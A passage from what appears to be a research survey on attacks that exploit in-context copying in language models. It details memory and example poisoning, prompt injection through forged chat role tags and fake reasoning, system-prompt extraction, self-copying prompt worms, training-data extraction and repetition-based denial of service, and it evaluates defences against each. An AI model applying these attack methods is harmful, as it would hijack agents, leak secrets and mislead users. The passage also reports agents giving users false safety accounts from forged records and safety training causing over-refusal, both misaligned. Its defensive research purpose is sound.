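|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reckless financial advice | 40.6% | 39.7% | 39.7% | 27.4% | 9.4% | 14.1% | 7.8% |
| False beliefs | 3.3% | 16.1% | 14.3% | 17.2% | 15.6% | 9.4% | 12.7% |

The financial examples had the most effect in small numbers, unlike the examples in many-shot jailbreaking. Liu and colleagues saw refusals rise as the prompt grew, which may have limited the effect. They used only one set of examples for this test, so the effect could also have declined because of the particular examples added or the length of the prompt.

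The effect depends on whether the prompt presents the text as behaviour to continue. When the team presented the same harmful answers to Gemini as document extracts, the rate of misaligned answers fell below 1%. In one test, adding an instruction to continue in the same manner raised the rate from zero to 68.0%. The same instruction with safe documents produced no misaligned answers. A store of examples is therefore more dangerous than a store of reference documents with identical content, because applications present examples as something to imitate.

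Misalignment rates also varied widely between models. After the financial examples, Grok 4.1 gave misaligned answers 10.9% of the time and Kimi K2.5 did so 1.6% of the time. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 gave none, but each was tested only 32 times per condition, so their true rates could be as high as about 10%.

### Filters and clean examples

Filters that flag improbable text work poorly against poisoned examples that read fluently. Replacing words with synonyms raised the average negative log-likelihood per token of the film reviews in He et al. only from 5.48 to 6.66. Having GPT-4 paraphrase the examples worked better. It raised Llama 2's accuracy from 20.4% to 80.2% when the attacker had added meaningless tokens, but only from 18.5% to 52.1% when the attacker had used synonyms. Paraphrasing clean examples lowered accuracy by 5.5 points.

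Zhao and colleagues tested five defences against their trigger sentence. The table gives averages for five OPT models on film reviews.

| Defence | Attack success | Accuracy on ordinary reviews |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.3% | 91.7% |
| Removing words that make the text less fluent | 87.0% | 88.4% |
| Translating the text and back | 93.6% | 88.6% |
| Rewriting the sentence structure | 67.7% | 79.1% |
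| Adding clean examples | 83.7% | 92.0% |
| Adding an instruction to avoid bias | 94.4% | 90.1% |

The only defence that cut the success rate by more than 11 points also made the classifier much less useful.

Clean examples did better against Zhou's attack. They recovered 40–86% of the lost accuracy on negative reviews when placed before the poisoned examples, and 0–63% when placed after them. The better position was reversed when the team used altered examples to obtain harmful answers, so developers can't assume that one position suits every task. With four altered examples, Llama 3.1 failed to refuse 62.0% of requests. The rate was 66.4% with clean examples placed first and 9.3% with them placed last. Zhou and colleagues scored these tests by the absence of refusal phrases, which is an unreliable measure, but the gap between the two positions is large.

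Dong and colleagues asked GPT-4o to flag MINJA's malicious questions, using either a prompt tailored to the medical agent or a general warning about risk.

| Agent | Flagged by tailored prompt | Flagged by general prompt | Ordinary questions wrongly flagged by general prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, first dataset | 131 of 135 | 123 of 135 | 34 of 50 |
| Medical, second dataset | 130 of 135 | 121 of 135 | 3 of 50 |
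| Shopping | 0 of 135 | 53 of 135 | 0 of 50 |
| Exam questions | 0 of 90 | 29 of 90 | 2 of 50 |

The tailored prompt worked only because its author already knew what the attack looked like.

### Provenance and voting

Recording where text came from and telling the model how far to trust it gave the best result in these studies. When Liu and colleagues added a system message marking the examples as untrusted evidence, misaligned answers fell from 40–56% to none in 105 for each of two attacks on two subjects. Gemini could still use facts found only in the marked text. The team tested fixed attacks, so an attacker who knew about the message might do better.

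Provenance is harder to establish in agent memory. In MINJA, the agent writes the malicious reasoning, so an author label would identify the agent. *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a similar problem in a defence that learns from attacks. After seeing a real attack, the defence wrote a rule that kept blocking such attacks but also caused a lasting loss of service.

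Voting offers a firmer guarantee. An application can divide the examples into fixed groups, ask the model for one answer per group and take the majority. An attacker who alters $r$ examples can change at most $r$ answers, so the result holds if the winning label led by more than $2r$ votes before the attack. If the clean vote was 18 to 2, seven altered examples can't overturn it. Voting would also help in the invented case where three flipped examples outweighed five correct ones, because each example would count for only one vote.

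The best measurements of voting as a defense against poisoning come from training data. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) trained 20 models on separate parts of a dataset and had them vote on each token. With 10% of the data poisoned, one attack's success rate fell from 35.7% to 1.5%. Applying this method to prompts would require many model calls per question, and each call would include fewer examples.

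Voting also fails if most of the retrieved examples are poisoned, which is the aim of *AgentPoison*. *When Agents Remember Too Much* says that A-MemGuard, a defence that checks whether memories agree, doesn't apply to memories that store facts, because they contain no reasoning to compare.

### Defences based on attention heads

None of the defences tested against these poisoned examples relies on analysing attention heads, an approach that is more developed for backdoors in a model's weights. *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks* (2025) bases a defence on heads that behave abnormally. *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) identifies heads that attend too much to a trigger and uses them to check a defence that retrains the model. Average attention to the trigger fell from 0.37 to 0.28 in Llama 2 7B and from 0.48 to 0.43 in Qwen3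 8B. An in-context backdoor leaves the weights unchanged, so these methods may not work against it.

Two studies examined the internals of models that were following bad examples. *Overthinking the Truth* found that when the labels were wrong, predictions read from an earlier layer were more accurate than those of the full model. This suggests that later layers cause some of the harm, but stopping early has not yet been tested as a defence against an attacker. Liu and colleagues found a direction in the residual stream of gpt-oss-20B that distinguished harmful text the model was told to continue from the same text presented neutrally. Steering against it lowered the rate of misaligned answers from 20.3% to between 12.5% and 18.8%, but this was not clearly better than steering in random directions.

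## Prompt injection through forged turns and copied text

In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions, rather than poisoned examples for the model to imitate, in a web page, email or other material that the model reads for someone else. The attacker can get around the rule against obeying such material by formatting it as part of the conversation, so that the model responds as if the user had written it. The attacker can also make the model repeat text from its context, which may reveal secrets or pass the attacker's instructions to another system.

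### Forged conversation turns

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a web page. The software places the page under the tool tag, in the same stream of tokens as the user's request. If the page contains what looks like the end of the tool result, followed by a new message from the user, the model may act on that message. Chat training has taught the model to do what the user's latest message asks, so the attacker doesn't need a persuasive argument.

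*ChatInject* (Chang, Jun and Lee, 2025) compares plain injected instructions with the same instructions inside forged role tags on two benchmarks. InjecAgent checks whether an agent calls the attacker's tool after reading one poisoned result, while AgentDojo runs whole tasks in settings such as banking and travel booking. The table shows attack success rates.

| Model | InjecAgent, plain | InjecAgent, forged tags | AgentDojo, plain | AgentDojo, forged tags |
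|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 | 8.5% | 39.4% | 17.5% | 54.8% |
| gpt-oss | 0.0% | 14.2% | 0.3% | 51.4% |
| Llama-4 | 50.1% | 79.4% | 1.0% | 17.2% |
| GLM-4.5 | 0.0% | 57.3% | 0.3% | 20.3% |
| Kimi-K2 | 15.7% | 67.4% | 5.9% | 29.3% |
| Grok-2 | 16.5% | 17.7% | 6.1% | 19.3% |

Chang and colleagues suggest that Grok-2 changed little on InjecAgent because its template marks roles lightly, so a forged tag carries less authority. The attacks also disrupted the user's own task. Qwen-3 completed 80.7% of AgentDojo tasks without an attack, 50.9% with a plain injection and 28.3% with forged tags.

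The team then replaced the single instruction with an invented seven-turn conversation in which an assistant gradually agrees to the attacker's request. With forged tags, this raised average success from 45.9% to 52.3% on InjecAgent and from 32.1% to 39.0% on AgentDojo, although it weakened the attack on Llama-4 and Kimi-K2 in AgentDojo. Longer conversations did not raise the success rate, but the agents completed fewer of the user's tasks. By contrast, the success of many-shot jailbreaking usually grows with the number of fake exchanges. The two results are compatible because the forged turns form one persuasive story and do not repeat a demonstration, but the results give no sign that forged turns work by accumulating examples.

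Keeping a model's template secret gives limited protection. Chang and colleagues attacked closed models using the published templates of related open models. On AgentDojo, the attack success rate rose from 6.4% to 40.1% for GPT-4o and from 8.2% to 37.0% for Grok-3, but only from 8.2% to 10.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Deng, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection*, searched automatically for layouts that work on models whose templates are unknown. Their attack succeeded in 79.8% of AgentDojo tests on average, mostly against commercial models such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3. Attacks using published templates from related open models succeeded in 54.1%. The team also examined 942 commercial agents and found more than 70 vulnerabilities that the vendors confirmed, some of which let an attacker steal data or run code. These findings don't show that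 criminals have used the vulnerabilities.

An attacker can also forge the record of a finished task. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) describes attacks that give coding agents false tool calls and results, such as a security check that never took place. In one test, the agents had to ask the user before merging a proposed code change. They based their explanation to the user on the forged record, so the malicious change looked safe. Requiring approval gives little protection when the user sees only the agent's mistaken account.

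### Style as a sign of who is speaking

Ye and colleagues found that style often outweighs role tags, and they measured the effect with linear probes on the model's internal activations. They trained the probes on identical passages of web text wrapped in different role tags, so the probes could learn only how the tags changed the activations.

In a conversation about gardening, the probes gave the model's reasoning an 85% probability of being reasoning with the correct tags, 83% with no tags, and 85% with the whole conversation under the user tag. In four open models, text written like a user's message kept a 76–88% probability of being from the user even under the tool tag.

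To test whether this affects behaviour, the team added fake reasoning, written in the target model's own style, to 313 harmful requests. Six OpenAI models that had complied with at most 4% of such requests now complied with about 60% on average. When the team rewrote the fake reasoning in a different style but kept the argument, the attack's success rate fell from 61% to 10%. The argument mattered much less, since absurd justifications worked 60% of the time and plausible ones 63%.

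Ye and colleagues also made 1,000 attempts to have an agent send out a secret file, using the same command each time but varying the text that introduced it. The attack succeeded in 2% of the attempts where the probes rated the command least like a user's message, and in 70% of those where they rated it most like one. Some introductions simply stated that the user had written what followed, which affected the probes' ratings much as a real tag did. This experiment is weaker evidence of cause than the rewriting test, because an introduction might make a command more persuasive in other ways. However, the ratings still predicted success among introductions that claimed the same role.

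### Why a real tag is more powerful than its spelling

Style is only part of the explanation. A model can receive a role tag as a single reserved token or as several ordinary tokens that spell the same characters. Both versions look identical in the web page and in the logs. The tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, determines which version the model receives, and the defender runs the tokenizer. *Same Bytes, Different Authority* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses this difference in tokenization to separate the effect of the reserved token from the effect of the text.

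Spelling a tag out makes the prompt 7 to 33 tokens longer, which might weaken an attack by itself. The team therefore made a control version that kept the reserved tokens but split ordinary words elsewhere to add the same number of tokens. They define the value of the reserved tokens as the difference in attack success rate (ASR):

$$\Delta = \mathrm{ASR}(\text{reserved, same length}) - \mathrm{ASR}(\text{spelled out})$$

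The table gives results for InjecAgent cases in which the attacker wants the agent to use a harmful tool. The last column is for injections with the roles written as plain words.

| Model | Reserved, same length | Spelled out | Δ (points) | Plain words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 83.4% | 75.3% | 8.1 | 20.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.8% | 39.7% | 58.2 | 51.6% |
| GLM-4.5 | 71.1% | 11.1% | 60.0 | 0.0% |
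| Seed-OSS-36B | 84.8% | 26.2% | 58.6 | 31.1% |

In three of the four models, the reserved tokens account for most of the attack's success. Qwen3-8B is the exception because it can recognise the forged turn by reasoning about its text. Suppressing that reasoning reduced success with the spelled-out tags to 35.8% and increased Δ to about 50 points.

These results conflict with an earlier test by Deng and colleagues, who also split the tags on Qwen3-8B. The probability of the attacker's tool call fell only from 100.00% to 99.99%, so they concluded that the reserved tokens didn't matter. Zhan and colleagues attribute the difference to the teams' metrics. Deng's team measured the probability of the tool call, which started above 99% in every case and so had almost no room to fall. Zhan's team measured the attack success rate, which fell by 54 points when they split the tags in the same way.

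Zhan's team then traced the effect to the vector that the model receives at the tag's position. When they replaced this vector in Llama-3.1 with that of the most similar ordinary token, the attack still succeeded 98.4% of the time. When they replaced it with the average of the vectors for the spelled-out pieces, the attack succeeded 58.4% of the time. The model seems to learn this response in chat training, where reserved tags appear only at real boundaries between turns. In all three pairs of models they compared, the chat-trained version favoured the reserved tags more than the one without chat training.

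Reserved tokens and style appear to be separate cues, and a model may act on either. The attack is hard to stop because removing the forged tags still leaves text that sounds like the user.

No study here shows that induction heads are what make forged turns work. The closest evidence is from Chang and colleagues, who made a small measurement of how models divide their attention between the user's instruction and the attacker's. Forged tags raised the attacker's share from 47% to 54% in Qwen-3 and from 49% to 68% in gpt-oss. The team did not switch off any heads, so the shift could be a result of the model accepting the forged turn rather than the cause. The vector experiments suggest that models learn to respond to a marker, which doesn't require them to match and copy an earlier passage.

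### Leaked system prompts and documents

Copying has a more direct role when an attacker wants to read the context, because a request can make the model recite it. This can expose retrieved documents as well as the system prompt, which developers write to customise a chatbot and which many regard as a trade secret.

Such leaks have happened outside the laboratory. *Why Are My Prompts Leaked?* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) tested 961 prompts, including 233 from a public collection of leaked instructions for custom versions of ChatGPT. The rest were task instructions, role-play prompts and descriptions of software functions.

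Larger models in the Pythia family leaked more than smaller ones. With Llama 2 7B, attackers were less likely to recover longer prompts in full but more likely to recover parts of them. For prompts averaging 663 tokens, attacks recovered at least one 12-token passage nearly every time. Function descriptions were more likely than ordinary instructions to leak in full, even though they contain web addresses and keys that are hard to guess. The model must therefore have copied these from the prompt.

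Liang and colleagues looked for the attention heads that do this. Let $p_t$ be token $t$ of the prompt and $g_t$ its copy in the model's answer. They scored each head by the geometric mean of the attention weights between the two:

$$S_h = \left(\prod_{t=1}^{N} A_h(g_t, p_t)\right)^{1/N}$$

The geometric mean penalises a head that fails to attend to the source token, even at a few steps. If a head gives the source token a weight of 0.5 at every step, its score is 0.5. If the weight drops to 0.001 at just one step in ten, the score falls to about 0.27. A high score therefore means that the head follows the prompt token by token, which appears as a diagonal line on a plot of the attention weights.

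In three successful attacks, eight to ten heads, mostly the same ones each time, had unusually high scores. They did not stand out in three failed attacks. This is consistent with a fixed group of heads copying the prompt, but six cases are very few. The comparison is also partly circular, because only a model that reproduces the prompt has copied tokens to attend from. Liang and colleagues suggest pruning these heads but do not report trying it.

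It is also uncertain whether these are induction heads. Taken literally, the formula measures how much a copied token attends to its own source, whereas an induction head attends one position further on, to the token it will promote next. The formula would describe an induction head if the researchers recorded each weight at the step that produced the token, but the definition doesn't make clear whether they did. Induction heads are probably involved in verbatim leaks, since Feucht and colleagues showed that models need token induction heads to copy nonsense exactly, but nobody in these studies has tested this on a leaked system prompt. Removing those heads might not keep a secret, because Feucht's team found that a model without them could still paraphrase.

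### Decoys against prompt leakage

Liang and colleagues used their analysis to design defences that need no retraining. The table shows how often attacks on Llama 2 7B still recovered text from the prompt.

| Change to the prompt | Whole prompt recovered | 12-token passage recovered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 48% |
| Instruction not to reveal it | 29% | 35% |
| Unfamiliar tokens inserted at random | 14% | 40% |
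| Rewritten to be less predictable | 59% | 54% |
| Instruction to refer only to short passages | 24% | 28% |
| Repeated meaningless text placed first | 6% | 12% |
| Fake prompt added | 9% | 9% |

Leaked prompts tended to be ones the model found predictable, so the researchers expected less predictable prompts to leak less, but rewriting prompts to be less predictable made them leak more. The two best defences are decoys. The attention plots still show the diagonal line that indicates copying, but it runs to the decoy instead of the real prompt, so the attacker gets worthless text.

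This is one of the clearer cases where studying attention suggested a useful defence. However, the tests used the same attack prompts as before, so they don't show what happens when an attacker knows about the decoy and asks for the text after it.

More recent studies differ on how well models protect secret information. *Just Ask* (2026) reports extracting system prompts from all 41 models it tested, including OpenAI's o1. It scores the results by how closely repeated extractions agree. Agreement is useful evidence when the true prompt is unknown, but a model could also invent the same plausible prompt each time. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026), eight models refused all 160 direct requests for a short secret number in their context, but the researchers could still recover information about the number from the models' other answers. A defence that only blocks verbatim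 copying would not prevent this kind of leak.

Leaked prompts can help with later attacks. *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* (2026) found that an injection worked much better when the attacker combined it with the agent's extracted system prompt. An attacker could also piece a prompt together from partial leaks.

### Prompts that copy themselves

A self-replicating prompt makes a model copy the prompt into its output. If another model reads that output, the process can repeat, much as a computer worm spreads between machines. In 2024 Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi demonstrated such a worm, called Morris II, against email assistants in a laboratory. An assistant that read an infected email copied the malicious text into its reply, and the recipient's assistant could later retrieve that reply from its store of past messages.

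Whether a worm spreads depends on more than copying. If an infected assistant sends $m$ messages, includes the prompt in a share $c$ of them, and each recipient's assistant later reads and obeys it with probability $q$, the average number of new infections is

$$R = m\,c\,q$$

The worm tends to die out when $R$ is below 1. In a hypothetical example with 20 messages, a copying rate of 50% and a 5% chance that the next assistant obeys, $R$ is $20 \times 0.5 \times 0.05 = 0.5$. A defender can stop the spread by reducing any of the three numbers enough to bring $R$ below 1, for example by requiring a person to approve outgoing messages.

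Exact copying probably relies on token induction heads, as with leaked prompts, but this is an inference from experiments on harmless text. A worm may not need an exact copy. Heads that copy meaning could be enough if a paraphrase still makes the next model pass the instruction on.

### Chat templates that bring out training data

Chat-template tokens can also make a model reproduce text that is not in its context. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) gave open models only the opening of a chat template, up to where a user's message would begin. The models wrote the user's message themselves, often followed by an answer. Developers usually introduce these tokens only after pretraining, so the team expected the output to resemble post-training data.

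They tested this on OLMo 2, whose developers publish its training data. They used an embedding model to compare each generated text with all 939,000 examples from one stage of OLMo 2's chat training. Because the embedding model measures similarity of meaning, it also catches copies with small changes. One generated maths question differed from a training example mainly in its wrong answer options. It scored 0.986 for similarity of meaning but only 0.699 for similarity of spelling, below the usual memorisation threshold of 0.9. The team estimates that matching by spelling would miss at least 90% of the extracted data.

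The looser measure can count a newly written question as memorised if it closely resembles an old one, which makes the results hard to compare with Nasr's 50-token test. The template itself had a moderate effect. The average similarity score was 0.892 with its opening and 0.857 with the end-of-text token alone.

The extracted data was still valuable. Barbero and colleagues trained OLMo 2 7B on about 930,000 extracted examples and compared the result with the same model trained on the original set.

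| Test | Original data | Extracted data |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 61.2% | 60.5% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 73.8% | 78.5% |
| Harder mathematics (MATH) | 20.8% | 17.1% |
| Following instructions (IFE) | 66.2% | 50.3% |

So a competitor could recover much of the benefit of a developer's training data from the finished model. The team used another model, Gemini 2.5, to filter and process the extracted examples, which may have improved them. A model trained by reinforcement learning also reproduced some of its training questions word for word, which surprised the researchers because that method doesn't directly reward reciting them.

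The attack does not apply directly to closed models, because their providers add the template themselves. It also has no established connection with induction heads. The prompt contains nothing to copy, and the researchers suspect the model associates the template with the data that appeared alongside it in training.

### Removing or escaping the tags

A defender can stop forged tags from reaching the model as reserved tokens by deleting them or by making the tokenizer encode them as ordinary text. Deleting tags worked in some tests against many-shot prompts, but attackers can disguise the tags. When Chang and colleagues randomly altered 10% of the characters in their forged templates, the attacks still succeeded more often than plain injections in all three models tested. Deng and colleagues added a tag filter to agents doing office tasks, and their attack's success rate fell only from 76.0%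 to 74.0% on GPT-4.1 and from 55.8% to 50.0% on Qwen-Flash.

Spelling out the tags is more reliable because it doesn't depend on recognising every disguise, and it leaves the text unchanged. It prevents most of the basic attack's successes on three of the four models Zhan's team tested. To see how long the benefit would last, the team also tested it against two attackers who adapt. One used six alternative spellings chosen in advance, and the other tried more than 100 on practice cases and kept the best.

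| Model | No defence | Tags spelled out, six alternatives | Tags spelled out, attacker searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 85.7% | 74.9% | 81.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.0% | 52.8% | 92.2% |
| GLM-4.5 | 72.0% | 26.3% | 70.4% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 84.8% | 33.0% | 72.6% |

By searching for alternatives, the attacker regained most of the success that the defence had removed. In three models, the best alternative used ordinary tokens whose vectors resemble those of the reserved tokens. The vector experiments would predict this result and explain why the defence fails, but they did not provide a way to fix it.

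In practice, the defence also misses some tokens. The standard option in Hugging Face's widely used software spells out only the tokens that a model's configuration file declares special. Of the 400 most-downloaded chat models on Hugging Face, 255 have configurations that omit some of the tokens marking tool calls and results. An attacker would want to forge those tokens in a poisoned tool result. A forged block made only of them was 9 to 20 points more successful when they were left as reserved tokens than when they were spelled out.

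### Warnings, detectors and training

Telling the model to ignore instructions between certain delimiters did not weaken the attack by Deng and colleagues, which succeeded on GPT-4.1 76.6% of the time with this defence and 76.0% without it. Chang and colleagues also found that forged turns succeeded more often against models given such warnings than plain injections did against models with no defence.

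A separate detector did better, cutting the success of Deng's attack on GPT-4.1 to 18.2%, but with the detector in place GPT-4o completed only 15.6% of its users' tasks. Chang's team saw the same problem with two detectors, including a commercial one. When a detector flags any part of a tool result, the system discards the whole result, which may leave the agent unable to continue.

Other defences train the model to separate instructions from data. StruQ puts the two in distinct parts of the prompt and fine-tunes the model to ignore instructions in the data part. SecAlign trains the model on pairs of answers to prefer the one that ignores the injected instruction. Meta SecAlign is a later open model built on the same approach. Zhan and colleagues propose running their comparison of reserved and spelled-out tags on all three, which would show whether the training stops forged tags from giving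 text authority or only teaches the model to recognise familiar attacks.

Ye and colleagues suspect that current safety training mostly teaches models to recognise known attacks. They point to research in which human attackers and adaptive attacks often succeeded close to 100% of the time against models with nearly perfect benchmark scores. This training can also make a model refuse legitimate requests from its own user, for example if it treats every request to upload a file as suspicious.

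Attention Tracker monitors selected attention heads that normally attend to the original instruction, and flags an attack when their attention moves to injected text. The heads were chosen for this behaviour rather than for copying, so the method doesn't depend on induction heads. The shifts that Chang and colleagues measured suggest that forged turns could produce such a signal, though the shift in Qwen-3 was only 7 points. Selected heads may show a larger change. The harder problem is that attention could move in the same way when a user wants the agent to follow instructions in a document.

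Role probes might avoid that problem, because software already tracks which text came from a tool and could use a probe to check whether the model represents that text as coming from the user. Ye and colleagues suggest using this check to catch injections before the model writes anything, but leave testing it to future work. An adaptive attacker would then look for text that the model obeys but the probe still classifies as tool output.

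## Weakening, removing or replacing the heads that copy

Filters, warnings and safety training leave a model's copying mechanism in place. A few research groups have changed the mechanism itself by weakening copying heads, removing them, or using a separate component to copy instead. Most of these groups wanted better text or a clearer account of how models learn, so they measured the drawbacks of reducing copying far more thoroughly than its effect on attackers.

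### Models that cannot stop repeating

When Nasr's team asked ChatGPT to repeat a word, it eventually wrote something else, but the same kind of request can also make a model repeat for too long. In *Induction Head Toxicity Mechanistically Explains Repetition Curse in Large Language Models*, Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked five open models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters to repeat a token between 2 and 512 times. Beyond a certain count, the answers suddenly became far longer than requested, and some ran to the maximum length the team allowed. Models tended to loop on common words and numbers and often stopped too early on rare tokens.

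Wang and colleagues argue that the models were not simply miscounting, because they usually wrote too many copies and rarely too few. This argument is weak, since a model that consistently undercounted the copies it had written would also write too many.

Their explanation is that induction heads come to dominate the output. Each new copy gives these heads another match, which makes the next copy more probable and leaves other heads with less influence. To measure this, the team first had to find the heads. They gave a model a random sequence in which the right answer was a token from earlier in the text, then a corrupted version with that token replaced. They ran the corrupted version again, substituting one head's output from the intact run, and calculated how much of the lost score this restored:

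$$I_h = \frac{\ell_{\text{patched}}-\ell_{\text{corrupt}}}{\ell_{\text{clean}}-\ell_{\text{corrupt}}}$$

Here $\ell$ is the model's raw score for the right token before the softmax. The team counted the top 2% of heads as induction heads and defined their dominance at step $t$ as their share of the total:

$$\tau_t = \frac{\sum_{h\,\in\,\text{induction}} |I_h(t)|}{\sum_{\text{all } h} |I_h(t)|}$$

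They call this the toxicity ratio and treat a value of 0.65 or more as toxic. In Qwen2.5-7B the ratio rose sharply during repetition and stayed fairly low on two sets of exam questions. However, a model that correctly repeats a word 500 times also has to copy at every step. A fairer test would compare runaway repetition with long repetition that ended on time.

### Turning induction heads down

Wang and colleagues propose dividing the output of each induction head by $\log(t+2)$, where $t$ is the number of tokens the model has written. After 510 tokens the divisor is about 6.2, so each head contributes 16% of its normal output. If a head's importance shrinks in the same proportion, the new ratio is

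$$\tilde\tau_t = \frac{\tau_t}{(1-\tau_t)\log(t+2)+\tau_t}$$

and a ratio of 0.65 falls to 0.23.

The method stopped the loops in Qwen2.5-7B, but when asked for 512 copies, the adjusted model wrote about 119. Dividing by $t$ instead of its logarithm gave about 187 copies, and halving the heads' output did not stop the loop. The adjustment made the model stop early but did not give it control over when to stop. The paper's text describes the logarithmic version as following counts accurately up to 512, but its table contradicts this.

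The evidence that the adjustment is harmless is also weak. Perplexity rose only from 2.21 to 2.25, but the team measured it on text the model had generated, and repetitive text is easy to predict. They acknowledge that suppressing induction heads could weaken learning from examples, but they reported no benchmark of it. The divisor depends only on the length of the answer, so by the 510th token of a long program, the induction heads would be at 16% strength even if the model had never started to loop.

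### Loops with different causes

In *Repetitions are not all alike*, Mahaut and Franzon (2025) found that two loops with identical text can have different causes. They gave Pythia 1.4B the first 50 characters of 16,000 human-written sentences and always took the most probable next token. The model looped in 82% of cases. They then made a second set of prompts, each containing one of the looping phrases twice, which led the model to produce the same loop by imitation.

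In the loops that followed ordinary text, the model was confident from the first cycle. In the imitated loops it was uncertain at first, and its confidence rose sharply at about the second cycle. Two attention heads contributed to both kinds of loop, but after ordinary text they took about two cycles longer to become fully active, perhaps because imitation takes over once the model has produced two copies of its own. After ordinary text, most heads pushed weakly towards the loop and none pushed strongly against it, whereas in the imitated loops a few heads provided much of the push towards repeating and several others pushed increasingly against it.

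Mahaut and Franzon inferred each head's contribution from its output and did not switch any heads off, so the evidence is correlational. The difference was also smaller in the 70-million-parameter Pythia model. If the difference is real, it narrows the claim by Wang and colleagues, whose prompts explicitly asked for repetition. Turning induction heads down might do little to stop a loop that starts in ordinary text, at least in its first cycles.

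The usual remedy for loops is to add randomness. In top-p sampling, the software ranks tokens by probability, keeps the smallest set whose combined probability reaches $p$, and picks from that set at random. With $p$ below 0.5, nearly all outputs still contained repetition, although the repeated text often changed. When the prompt already contained several cycles, an imitated loop stayed close to its original wording even at high $p$.

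### Loops as a way to waste computation

An attacker can cause a loop on purpose. Every token takes computing time, so a looping answer can slow a service down for other users and raise the provider's bills. In the *LingoLoop Attack* (2025), slightly altered images made Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a model that takes images and text as input, generate text up to its output limit at every limit tested. Its answers to unaltered images averaged 68 tokens.

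*Uncovering Uncontrolled Repetition through Residual Stream Dynamics* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared four defences against loops caused by images or text. The table averages the results over eight combinations of attack and model, covering three vision-language models of 3 to 7 billion parameters.

| Defence | Answers that looped | Average length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.5% | 2,693 |
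| Fixed limit on length | 84.0% | 618 |
| Ban on repeating a sequence of tokens | 1.5% | 26 |
| AUSteer (steers single activation dimensions) | 48.0% | 1,865 |
| TRC (weakens part of one early layer) | 28.5% | 864 |

TRC, the team's own method, compares what each layer adds to the residual stream in successive cycles of a loop, selects an early layer, and scales down the parts of the stream there that changed most. The abstract reports a 57% reduction, but the table shows a reduction of 57 percentage points. Every loop rate is a multiple of 4%, which suggests about 25 samples per combination, so the results for single combinations are rough.

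The crudest rule worked best against loops and required no knowledge of the model's internals. It forbids any token that would complete a repeat of a sequence of a set length that the model has already written. If that length is four tokens and a contract's name takes five, the model can write the name once but can't finish it the second time. Repeated lines of code would cause the same problem. The team's ordinary tests were questions about images, which usually need only short answers, so they would hardly reveal this problem. Loop rate and length also don't show whether the attacked request received a useful answer, and with an average of 26 tokens, it may not have.

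Blocking repetition would not stop every attack of this kind. *Prompt-Induced Over-Generation as Denial-of-Service* (2025) describes attacks that make a model less likely to produce the token that ends its answer. The output can be long without repeating, so a service that blocks repetition still needs a length limit. That limit also caps how long a loop can run, though it does not prevent the loop.

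### Training without credit for copying

All of these methods act on a model that has already learned to copy. HAPAX, the training method in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, removes much of the reason to learn it. The name comes from *hapax legomenon*, a linguist's term for a word that occurs only once in a text. During normal training, a model adjusts its weights to make each next token more probable. HAPAX ignores its performance on any token that an induction head could have predicted. The ignored positions are

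$$M = \{\,j : (x_{i-1},x_i)=(x_{j-1},x_j)\ \text{for some earlier } i\,\}$$

and the loss is the average NLL over the remaining positions $U$:

$$L = -\frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{t\in U}\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

In "the red kite and the red fox", with one token per word, the second "red" doesn't count, because "red" already followed "the" earlier. The second "the" does count, because it follows "and" for the first time. The model still reads the whole sentence, so later predictions can use the repeated words.

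The researchers trained billion-parameter models on 41.7 billion tokens of The Pile. HAPAX excluded 31.7% of these tokens from the loss. A stricter variant also excluded near-repetitions, such as the same word with and without a leading space, which raised the share to 52.5%. They tested whether each model could finish a random 25-token sequence that it had already seen once. Accuracy was 66% lower than an ordinary model's with HAPAX and 89% lower with the stricter variant.

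The smaller amount of training signal did not cause the drop. As a control, the team trained a model with the same number of tokens excluded at random positions. After 5,000 training steps, the control model had 93.5% accuracy on random repetition, close to the ordinary model's 93.7%, while the HAPAX model had 13.3%.

HAPAX reduced copying but did not eliminate it. The ten heads that best matched earlier occurrences gave the right position 40% of their attention on average, compared with 61% in the ordinary model. Six of those ten attended to the correct token but made it less probable. The team also found that random, untrained heads begin to match earlier occurrences slightly once an earlier layer supplies information about previous tokens. Such patterns may therefore appear even when training gives little reward for copying.

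### Which abilities survived

The researchers separate extractive tasks, where the answer is in the prompt, from abstractive ones, where the model must produce an answer that isn't in the prompt, such as the capital of Egypt after seeing other countries paired with their capitals. Accuracy fell sharply on extractive tasks, from 95.6% to 17.1% for picking the first of five listed words and from 72.0% to 19.9% for finding a person's name in a sentence.

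Accuracy on abstractive tasks stayed mostly intact. The table shows accuracy with five demonstrations, and the last two columns exclude any demonstration with the same answer as the test question.

| Type of task (number) | Ordinary | HAPAX | Ordinary, answer not shown | HAPAX, answer not shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic (8) | 28.6% | 27.3% | 25.7% | 31.7% |
| Linguistic (4) | 30.3% | 39.8% | 30.3% | 39.9% |
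| Factual knowledge (11) | 18.1% | 18.8% | 12.4% | 21.4% |
| Translation (8) | 4.3% | 6.1% | 4.3% | 6.1% |
| Sentence-level (3) | 39.2% | 9.4% | 4.7% | 18.1% |
| All (34) | 20.6% | 19.5% | 15.1% | 22.1% |

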